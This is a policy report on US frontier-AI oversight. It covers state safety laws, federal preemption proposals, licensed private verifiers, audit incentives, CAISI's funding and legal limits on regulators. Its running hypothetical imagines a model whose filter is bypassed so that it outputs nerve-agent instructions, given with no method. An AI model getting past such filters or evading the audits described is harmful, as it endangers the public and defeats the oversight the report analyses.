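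None of these laws lets officials order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing an ownership statement and paying its share of the office's costs. But the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

### How the audit duty survived only in Illinois

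California and New York both considered requiring outside audits. Amendments described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have made developers hire a third party every year to check that they were following their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. CSIS reports that legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required third-party review, but the requirement met fierce opposition and the signed version did not include it.

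Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and they did not restore the audit requirement. New York's office could probably demand more detail about any outside evaluators a developer uses, but it probably could not make a developer hire an auditor, because its power to add duties concerns reporting and publication.

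Illinois kept its audit after negotiating the details. The Daily Herald reports that legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications and the audit's contents in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The bill then passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

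The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a compliance audit, not an evaluation of the models, although the Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, suggests that auditors will test them. The auditor must check compliance with a whole section of the Act, not just the framework. That section also requires reports on new models and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

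Suppose Quarry switches on its chemistry filter, as its framework requires. It then announces that nobody can get past the filter, although its own engineers have. An auditor who checked only whether Quarry followed its framework would find nothing wrong. An Illinois auditor would have to consider whether the announcement was materially misleading.

### Why supporters want to keep state laws

The states' best argument is that they acted while Congress did not. California's law has been in force for 11 months. If the next Congress also fails to pass a law on frontier models, large developers will still be legally required to publish and follow safety frameworks.

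States can also try designs that Congress can later copy or avoid. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. The Illinois audit, by contrast, has already spread to the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced two months after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. The act's audit clause repeats several sentences from SB 315 almost word for word, including the ban on tying the auditor's fee to the result. If Congress had barred state AI laws for ten years, as it considered doing in 2025, Illinois could not have tried the audit.

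Finally, state officials could act if a federal office were slow, understaffed or under political pressure. The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, and voters elect the attorneys general of all three states. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called state lawmakers a "backstop for tech accountability" when he objected to the June draft of the federal bill, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

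At present the backstop is fairly weak. Quarry would face a maximum fine of $1 million in California for leaving its promised filter off for 30 days, if the court counted that as one violation. The maximum under the FRONTIER Act would be $30 million. The state laws also require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so thieves could copy Quarry 5 and spend months learning to misuse it before Quarry had to tell any of the three states. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of the theft itself.

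### Why the White House wants one national rule

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", according to CSIS. The order is in force but cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid, for example because it interferes with commerce between states. The White House therefore asked Congress in March 2026 to override state laws on AI development.

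The practical argument against state AI rules is that developers can't follow 50 sets of them. A company normally releases the same model across the country, so it must either meet the strictest state's demands everywhere or stay out of that state. Meeting them everywhere also raises a question of democracy, because California legislators would decide how a Texas company trains a model for customers in Florida.

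Lawyers disagree about how fragmented state AI laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that Illinois's SB 315 adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois, New York and California laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have become a national standard in practice. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

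The second view is closer to the truth for frontier models. State laws would really conflict if one required something that another banned, and these three laws contain no obvious example. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The developer must still send similar documents to several offices, and this duplication could get worse if many more states pass laws. Michigan is considering its own mandatory audit, and a developer could eventually need several auditors with different qualifications to examine the same records.

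The states have already tried to limit duplication. California and New York can let a developer follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, although New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would go further and accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole Act, if those rules include an equivalent independent audit. California and Illinois also stop their cities from regulating frontier models, so they evidently see some value in uniform rules.

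The White House and its allies have a stronger argument about national security. If a model gives someone useful advice on a biological weapon, a state emergency office probably lacks the classified information to judge the danger. It may also be unable to find out whether a foreign government has obtained the model. And each state that collects sensitive reports gives hackers another place to steal them from.

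This is a good reason not to let 50 states decide which models are too dangerous to release. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require companies to publish their plans, follow them and report failures, none of which requires state officials to make that decision. A prosecutor does not need to know how to make a pathogen to prove that a company left a filter off. The argument would also be more persuasive if a federal body were legally required to make the judgements that states cannot.

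### One audit under three preemption rules

The federal proposals differ on how much state law they would leave in place. Suppose that a bill with the FRONTIER Act's thresholds has become law and the Illinois audit duty has begun. A company called Quarry had revenue of $600 million last year and has spent $800 million on AI over the past three years. Its revenue makes it large under Illinois law, so it needs a yearly audit. But its AI spending is below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, so it has no federal audit duty.

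**Under the July FRONTIER Act, nobody would have to audit Quarry.** The House text bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reports. The ban covers all AI developers, including those too small for the federal audit. Illinois could still make an audit a condition of selling AI to state agencies, because the bill lets states set rules for their own purchases.

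Illinois might argue in court that its audit requirement is not a "new" obligation, because it became law in 2026. The bill does not define "new", but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which makes the argument harder to win. A state attorney general who had opted in to federal enforcement could not demand an audit either, because Quarry would have no federal duty to get one.

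The July bill also creates a timing gap because its ban on state rules has no delayed start date. The ban would apply from enactment, up to a year before large developers had to publish a federal framework. If it covers existing laws, California could be unable to enforce SB 53 for months before the federal replacement begins. The July ban would displace fewer state laws on AI development than the June draft, but it has no end date, whereas the June ban would have lasted three years.

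**Under Trahan's November revision, Illinois could keep its audit.** Both the revision and the outline of a proposed SAFE AI Act would make federal law a floor, so stronger state laws would stand. Quarry would at first need only the Illinois audit, because federal law would not require one. If its AI spending later passed $1 billion, it would need a federal audit too. One audit firm could presumably do most of the work for both, but it would also have to check Quarry's public statements for Illinois.

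"Stronger" is hard to define here. Illinois covers some companies that the FRONTIER Act would leave out, and its auditor checks more, but the federal bill has higher penalties and a broader definition of a serious incident. If the laws were compared duty by duty, Illinois would keep its audit while the federal rule governed the reporting of stolen weights, whereas comparing them as a whole could start a long lawsuit over which is stricter. The outcome will therefore depend largely on the final wording of the revision and of the SAFE AI Act, which is still an outline.

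**Under ARI's proposal, whether states keep their frontier AI laws would depend on the quality of the federal law.** ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets minimum conditions that Congress should meet before it displaces any of these state laws. They include mandatory standards set by government, tests before release, and independent checks that the government would carry out until a healthy private market exists. The July bill would probably fail the last condition because it relies on private auditors and verifiers from the start, and Illinois would then keep its audit requirement.

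If Congress passed a law that met all the conditions, ARI would allow preemption only for the specific functions Congress had expressly taken over. A federal law that took over model testing but did not mention compliance audits would leave the Illinois audit in place. If the law expressly took over those audits too, it would preempt the Illinois audit. ARI therefore accepts part of the White House's argument. It would guarantee states freedom from federal interference only on matters other than cybersecurity, loss of control, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones, which are the main dangers the three state laws address.

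ARI's conditions are advice to Congress, and a judge could not easily decide whether a federal system was "truly strong". But ARI also wants states to keep their full authority until Congress has both enacted and implemented the system, and lawmakers could turn that into a workable rule. For example, Illinois could keep enforcing its audit requirement against a developer until that developer had published its first federal audit. Quarry would then stay under the Illinois rule until its spending passed $1 billion and a federal auditor had reported.

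## The case for licensed private verifiers

Officials could also leave most of the checking to private firms and focus on supervising those firms. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the FRONTIER Act are a version of it.

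### How a regulatory market works

In a regulatory market, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses several private bodies to check whether companies meet it. Each company must hire one of these bodies but can choose which. The bodies compete on price and test quality, while the government inspects their work and can revoke their licenses.

Suppose the government decides that no more than one beginner in 1,000 should be able to get a working recipe for a toxic agent from Quarry 5, the hypothetical model from earlier sections. One verifier recruits 3,000 volunteers, because if all of them fail, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. The trial takes four months. A second verifier builds an AI agent that imitates beginners and makes the same number of attempts overnight. If the second verifier can show officials that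 the AI agent succeeds about as often as people do, Quarry will probably hire it, and the first verifier will have to improve. An agency that had written the volunteer trial into a rule would need another round of public comments to change it.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, and its allies rely heavily on this argument about speed. Hadfield, who developed the IVO model with colleagues at Fathom, defended it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that Congress should not simply pay CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking an AI model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe, and they will have to rebuild their methods as models improve.

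Hadfield thinks the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. If the law required developers to hire verifiers, such groups would have paying customers, and investors would have a reason to fund more of them. Private firms can also pay engineers market salaries and hire them in weeks, which a federal office usually cannot do.

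But her argument poses a problem for licensing. If nobody knows how much testing is enough, officials will struggle to tell a good verifier from a bad one. A regulatory market also needs a measurable outcome. Hadfield writes that under the June draft of the federal bill, CAISI would have worked with other agencies and outside experts to set the acceptable level of risk. The July FRONTIER Act has only a formula: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could apply it to Quarry 5 and reach opposite conclusions.

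### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Under the House of Representatives text, an applicant would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers fixed problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on the decision.

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" acceptable safety in the models it assessed. That is a demanding test when the science of assessing AI models is so young. If the Under Secretary applied it strictly, nobody might get a licence, and the largest developers' duty to hire a verifier might never begin. Applying it loosely would make a licence weak evidence that a verifier's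 plan was adequate.

A licensed verifier would examine both the models a developer released and those it used only internally. It could hire specialists, such as a chemistry laboratory, but would remain responsible for their work. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay bad news.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods became obsolete, or whose verified models turned out not to be acceptably safe. In the second case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so verifiers would have a good reason to document the problems they find.

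The rule on obsolete methods would hold verifiers to the speed Fathom promises. But the bill doesn't specify whether a verifier would need permission to change its approved plan. If the Under Secretary's rules required permission for every new test, private verifiers would lose much of their advantage over an agency.

This licensing system is only a proposal, and it may not be in the next bill to advance. In September, Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance before 2027 was a different one, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting.

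### From a bad finding to an emergency order

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and Quarry has grown large enough to need a licensed verifier. It hires a firm called Plumbline, which reports that Quarry 5 is acceptably safe. Then a Plumbline chemist finds that a series of innocent-looking questions gets past the filter and produces full instructions for a nerve agent. At noon on 1 March, Plumbline concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would set these deadlines:

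| Latest date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 4 March, noon | Plumbline refers the danger to the Commerce Secretary |
| 8 March | Plumbline sends the Under Secretary and Quarry a report that explains the problem and recommends fixes |
| 15 March | Quarry tells Plumbline what it has done or plans to do |
| 22 March | Plumbline gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
| 29 March | Quarry sends its response and Plumbline's opinion to the Under Secretary |

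The Secretary could issue a provisional emergency order without waiting for this correspondence. If Plumbline had judged the danger serious but not imminent, it would not have to make the referral. The Under Secretary would learn of the problem by 8 March, and Quarry could keep selling the model while the rest of the correspondence continued.

The 72-hour limit is weaker than it looks, because it starts only when the verifier reaches its conclusion. Plumbline could spend six weeks debating whether the danger was "imminent" and still meet the deadline. A developer's 72 hours to report a safety incident would start earlier, once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Congress could apply the same trigger to verifiers.

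The bill also sets no deadline for the Secretary to answer a referral. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of an emergency order, but not of a decision to ignore Plumbline's warning. A private verifier therefore can't force officials to act, though it can make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

### California's voluntary version

California has gone further than Congress in that its system is law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405 on 9 September 2026. S.B. 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary framework, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

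The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them, and when they should lose that status. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and on any changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

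But the law lacks two parts of a regulatory market. It doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, and it doesn't set a level of safety for IVOs to check. An earlier version would have created a seven-member commission to publish two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. Legislators dropped the commission.

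A company might still want an audit for its value in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under S.B. 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a user claims that Quarry 5 caused an injury, for example, Quarry can show the court that it had the model audited, but the user can still win. This benefit is modest, and much smaller than in the version McNerney introduced in 2025, which would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The weaker version seems wiser while nobody knows how reliable the audits will be.

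From 1 January 2029, A.B. 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit without joining a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checked whether Quarry was following its safety framework, as California's S.B. 53 requires, would probably have to register, but a laboratory that only tested Quarry 5's knowledge of chemistry probably would not.

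Registered auditors must keep their records for ten years and may not audit systems they helped design. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role in its subject as an employee of the company. An earlier version of the law would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead. If an auditor breaks the law, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

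The FRONTIER Act would ban states from putting new obligations on AI developers. Both laws would probably survive it, because S.B. 813 puts no obligations on developers and A.B. 1405 puts its obligations on auditors. MLex (2026) expects other states to pass similar laws next year.

### Anthropic's June framework and October bill

Anthropic's proposals would require outside evaluation without first building a licensing system. Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, a developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The requirement would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

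The evaluator would examine the developer's models and safeguards and publish a review of its latest risk report, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models were. The developer could generally not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. The framework recommends only "exploring" a licensing system.

The six-month plan would start sooner. If the Under Secretary finished the FRONTIER Act's rules in 180 days and issued the first licence three months later, the largest developers could still wait another year to hire a verifier, or about 21 months in all. But the six-month plan would rely on whatever evaluators existed at the time, and officials would have no licence to revoke if one was careless. Under one option in the framework, an agency could fine the developer, or stop it from releasing more models, if its evaluator was unqualified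 or lacked the time and access to do the work properly.

Anthropic also offered Congress several ways to limit the agency's power, one of which would make the evaluator extremely important. Under it, the agency could not act on its own view of a model's risk, but it could act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant danger, or if the process had been defective. If government chemists discovered the hole in Quarry's filter but a qualified evaluator with full access had called the model safe, the agency might be unable to restrict the model.

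In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

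The October bill was also narrower than Anthropic's own June proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a power to block or deter dangerous models, going beyond existing proposals in Congress. The June framework's options covered any "significant" risk of catastrophe, and some would have let an agency act without going to court first. In June, Anthropic also opposed displacing state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as its framework. The October bill would have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

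Requiring the government to go to court protects developers from a vindictive official, and the June framework listed this as one possible safeguard. But if evaluators were also unlicensed and the government had to show an imminent danger, it could do little about a model with serious but not yet urgent problems.

### Should the government do the checking first?

The advocacy group ARI doubts that there are enough good verifiers to build a system on. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, argues that no healthy market exists today, so the government needs more inspectors to do the checking itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations also described a shortage when they objected to A.B. 1405, calling the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly Committee quotes.

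ARI would introduce private verifiers in three phases, separately for each of five areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control:

- **Phase one:** Government examiners do all the work. They test the models, and a dedicated team inspects each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.
- **Phase two:** Once an official certifies that enough accredited verifiers exist in an area, each developer also needs an examination by a verifier of its choice.
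- **Phase three:** Two private verifiers examine each developer. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The private verifiers would check only whether developers followed their own frameworks. The government would always judge whether a framework was good enough, and officials would still do some of the compliance examinations. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have private verifiers judge whether frameworks were adequate.

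Fathom's supporters could reply that a market will never develop if its only possible customers are already using a free government service. Phase one gives investors little reason to start a verification firm, since nobody can say when phase two will begin. ARI accepts that a market may never emerge and designed its plan to work without one. The plan therefore requires the government to recruit experts it has had trouble hiring, though ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also seem to have some doubts about the market, because their bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there were enough licensed verifiers.

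It may be best to choose between public and private auditors task by task. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in other industries and concluded that the choice depends on how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the auditor's information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. They would involve public bodies directly in the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, could handle governance and security audits and tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

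By these criteria, a private firm could check Quarry's records and try to get past its filter from outside. Government scientists would examine the model with its safeguards removed and decide whether its instructions for a nerve agent were correct. This division favours ARI's plan for the most dangerous tests and Fathom's for more routine work. The government would still need a large staff, which Stein and colleagues thought might number in the hundreds in the United States.

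### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

A developer that can choose its verifier may prefer a lenient one. If Plumbline fails Quarry 5 and a rival would have passed it, Quarry has a reason to switch, and other developers will notice. Verifiers would then compete by being lenient instead of by improving their tests, much as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

The FRONTIER Act's main defence is the threat of losing a licence. Suppose that being lenient lets Plumbline keep a contract worth $20 million a year, and that its licence is worth $100 million. If officials have a 1% chance of catching it in a given year, its expected loss is only $1 million:

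0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

Verifiers stop gaining from leniency once their chance of being caught reaches 20%. Catastrophes are too rare to expose many bad verifiers, so officials would have to repeat some tests. The bill would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments for this purpose, and under ARI's plan government examiners would always do some of the work. Both approaches require enough government experts, so private verifiers reduce the government's need for technical staff less than their supporters hope.

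Lawsuits would add little pressure under the July bill, which gives licensed verifiers almost complete immunity when a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed leads to harm. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which plaintiffs would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an attack destroyed $2 billion of property but hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the verifier even if it had lied. The bill prohibits such lies but sets no fine for them, so the verifier's main risk would again be losing its licence.

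Some liability protection is reasonable, because one large judgment could bankrupt any verifier and few firms would enter the market unprotected. Permanent immunity would be a worse design than ARI's, which would allow limited protection while government examiners are checking the same things, then reduce it as the public comes to depend on private verifiers.

ARI would also send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. The limit would be hard to apply in such a small market. With a 30% limit, a verifier with no other income would need at least four clients. If there were five very large developers and each hired one verifier, only one verifier could have enough clients, and there would be no competition. ARI's third phase would create more work, because each developer would need two verifiers in each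 of five areas:

5 developers × 5 areas × 2 verifiers = 50 assignments

At four clients each, that could support up to 12 verifiers.

A common fund would not remove evaluators' incentive to please developers if developers still chose who got the work. Anthropic's June framework suggests that agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment is the most direct remedy for "evaluator shopping", but it would also end the competition for customers that is supposed to produce better tests in a regulatory market. Evaluators would compete for government ratings instead, and officials would need to know enough about testing to rate them accurately.

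## Expertise, speed and political control: how the possible homes compare

Officials need to understand frontier models to license private verifiers, write safety rules or order a developer to stop. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But it has little money and has had three leaders since April.

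### CAISI and its British counterpart

Roll Call reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026. Transformer puts the figure at about $15 million by adding one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and also has no power to block a model. The British science department allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025), almost six times Transformer's figure for CAISI.

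| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK total | More than 100 technical staff |
| Pay for researchers | $120,579 to $195,200 in one advertisement | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $194,000) |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by the end of 2025/26 |

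The British staff and testing figures come from DSIT, and the pay range comes from a copy of a job advertisement on Jobs Radar. The budget gap will probably widen, because in October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the 2026 level of funding, Congress would take 16 years to appropriate that much for CAISI.

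H.R. 9363, the House bill that would give CAISI a legal basis, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew one to remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

Low federal pay is part of the problem. NIST advertised the CAISI research post in the table in December 2025, and the highest salary on its 2026 pay chart for San Francisco is $197,200. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies frequently receive twice the cap on most federal pay, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. If the cap is $197,200, that is about $394,000 for new PhDs and $986,000 or more for senior researchers. Even the top of the special pay scale in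 the June draft of the federal bill, the vice president's official salary of roughly $290,000, would have been about $100,000 less than new PhDs frequently receive at AI companies.

Pay can't explain everything, though. The British institute's top salaries are about the same as CAISI's, yet it has more than three times the staff. It can afford more posts, and it recruits largely in London, where AI companies generally pay less than in San Francisco. CAISI can already skip some of the usual federal hiring steps, which makes hiring faster but doesn't fund more posts. NIST, for example, advertised another of its research posts under a "direct-hire" power for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates.

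CAISI's leaders have also left quickly. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, a decision that Transformer links partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned three months later. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, became CAISI's acting head as well. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November ABC News reported that CAISI still didn't have one. The British institute has changed leaders too. It got an interim director in September 2025, and in November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors.

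A bigger difference is how much each government uses its testers. Transformer reports that CAISI tested Anthropic's models days before the June export controls but had little influence on that decision. The same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their new models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form, which weakens this evidence, but neither Congress nor the public can tell without publication.

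Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think the closer connection could bring it more attention and money. There is some support for the second view in Britain, where the AI institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The British institute still publishes research, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if politics starts to affect it.

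### How long a new regulator takes to start work

The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took three times as long to get from its founding law to its first major rule:

| Step | Date | Days after the law |
|---|---|---|
| President Obama signed the law | 21 July 2010 | 0 |
| The bureau opened | 21 July 2011 | 365 |
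| It issued its first major rule, on sending money abroad | 20 January 2012 | 548 |
| It issued a rule that lenders must check whether borrowers can repay a mortgage | 10 January 2013 | 904 |

Lenders had another year before they had to follow the mortgage rule. If Quarry, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, finished a new model every four months, it would release seven in those 904 days.

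The bureau also had help that an AI office might not get. The Federal Reserve had already published drafts of both rules, and it funded the bureau, so the bureau did not have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. Many of the bureau's first employees came from existing bank regulators.

Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would require the Senate to confirm the head of the AI office, which could recreate a problem the CFPB faced. Republican senators blocked the first nominee for CFPB director, and without a director the bureau could not use its new powers over companies that weren't banks. Obama installed the nominee in January 2012 without a Senate vote, during a disputed recess.

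Even an office with a full staff would struggle to finish in 180 days. The White House budget office can normally take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule and another 90 to review the final version. Agencies often give the public 60 days to comment in between:

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

Even if the budget office finished each review in 30 days, these steps would take 120 days. The Under Secretary would have 60 days left to hire people, write the rules and answer the comments. An agency that misses a deadline usually keeps its power to issue the rule, but someone can sue to make it act faster. The law that created the CFPB set rulemaking deadlines, and regulators missed well over half of those that fell in its first two years.

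Commerce has a somewhat better record. Congress funded the department's subsidy programme for semiconductor factories in August 2022, and Commerce invited the first applications 203 days later. It took about 13 months to finish the rules limiting recipients' expansion in China. That programme began with billions of dollars and a large budget for staff, neither of which the July FRONTIER Act provides.

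Testing can start sooner than rulemaking because it needs only willing developers. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements nine months after the Biden administration announced it, and three months later it published an evaluation done with the British institute. A new national laboratory would be slower, since the Federation of American Scientists estimates that recent federal research centres took about 18 months to set up. An office that already had the legal power to stop a model could act at once, as Commerce did with export controls in June.

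### What the Supreme Court left of independence

Supporters of a separate agency could once promise that the president could not dismiss its leaders over a disagreement. They relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled for the estate because it considered the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and therefore outside the president's executive power. Congress could limit the reasons for dismissing such officials, and Congress went on to protect the members of dozens of commissions this way.

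The Supreme Court overruled what remained of that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses part of it. Otherwise, he reasoned, voters could not hold the president responsible for how officials carry out the law.

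Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that independent agencies date back to 1887 and that the Constitution does not mention removal. She also predicted "chaos" over the questions the majority left open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The decision covers only the FTC, but its reasoning probably applies to any AI commission with real power. The Court treated issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies as executive power. A commission that wrote safety rules for Quarry and punished it for breaking them would do at least two of these. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection against dismissal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". An AI commission would have no such tradition. Housing it inside the Fed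 probably wouldn't help, since the president can dismiss the director of the CFPB, which is part of the Fed.

Congress may still be able to limit the president's power to dismiss the head of a body that only tests models and publishes the results. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it accepted that some offices may have no such power. It cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. Congress could therefore try giving CAISI's director a fixed term and protection from dismissal, while another official handled rules and penalties. This arrangement is untested, and it would be harder to defend if the law required developers to hand over their models. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court as saying that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" Congress's instructions against private parties.

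The Court also left open how freely the president can dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The Under Secretary in the July FRONTIER Act, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, would probably be one. This may matter little in practice, because a president who could not dismiss the Under Secretary directly could order the Secretary to do it, and dismiss a Secretary who refused.

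Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the separate problem that Congress gave the older commissions great power on the understanding that they would be independent, and would probably need a two-thirds majority to take it back over a president's veto. Congress has not yet granted such power over AI, so it can still avoid that mistake. Any broad power it grants in 2027 would also pass to later presidents.

### What happens when an AI law is vague

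The Court has also given regulators less freedom to interpret their own laws. From 1984, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The dispute was over a federal law that let officials put observers on fishing boats but did not specify who would pay for them on herring boats. The agency had made the owners pay. An AI law that required "independent review" without specifying who pays would be open to a similar lawsuit.

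Suppose a new law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer called Quarry uses 10^24 operations to train a small model on answers from Quarry 5, its much larger model. The small model picks up most of Quarry 5's skill in chemistry, so the agency wants to count the operations that trained Quarry 5 as well. Before 2024, a court might have accepted this as a reasonable reading of "trained with". Now a judge would ask whether it was the best reading. If the judge decided it wasn't, the small model could go unregulated until Congress changed the law.

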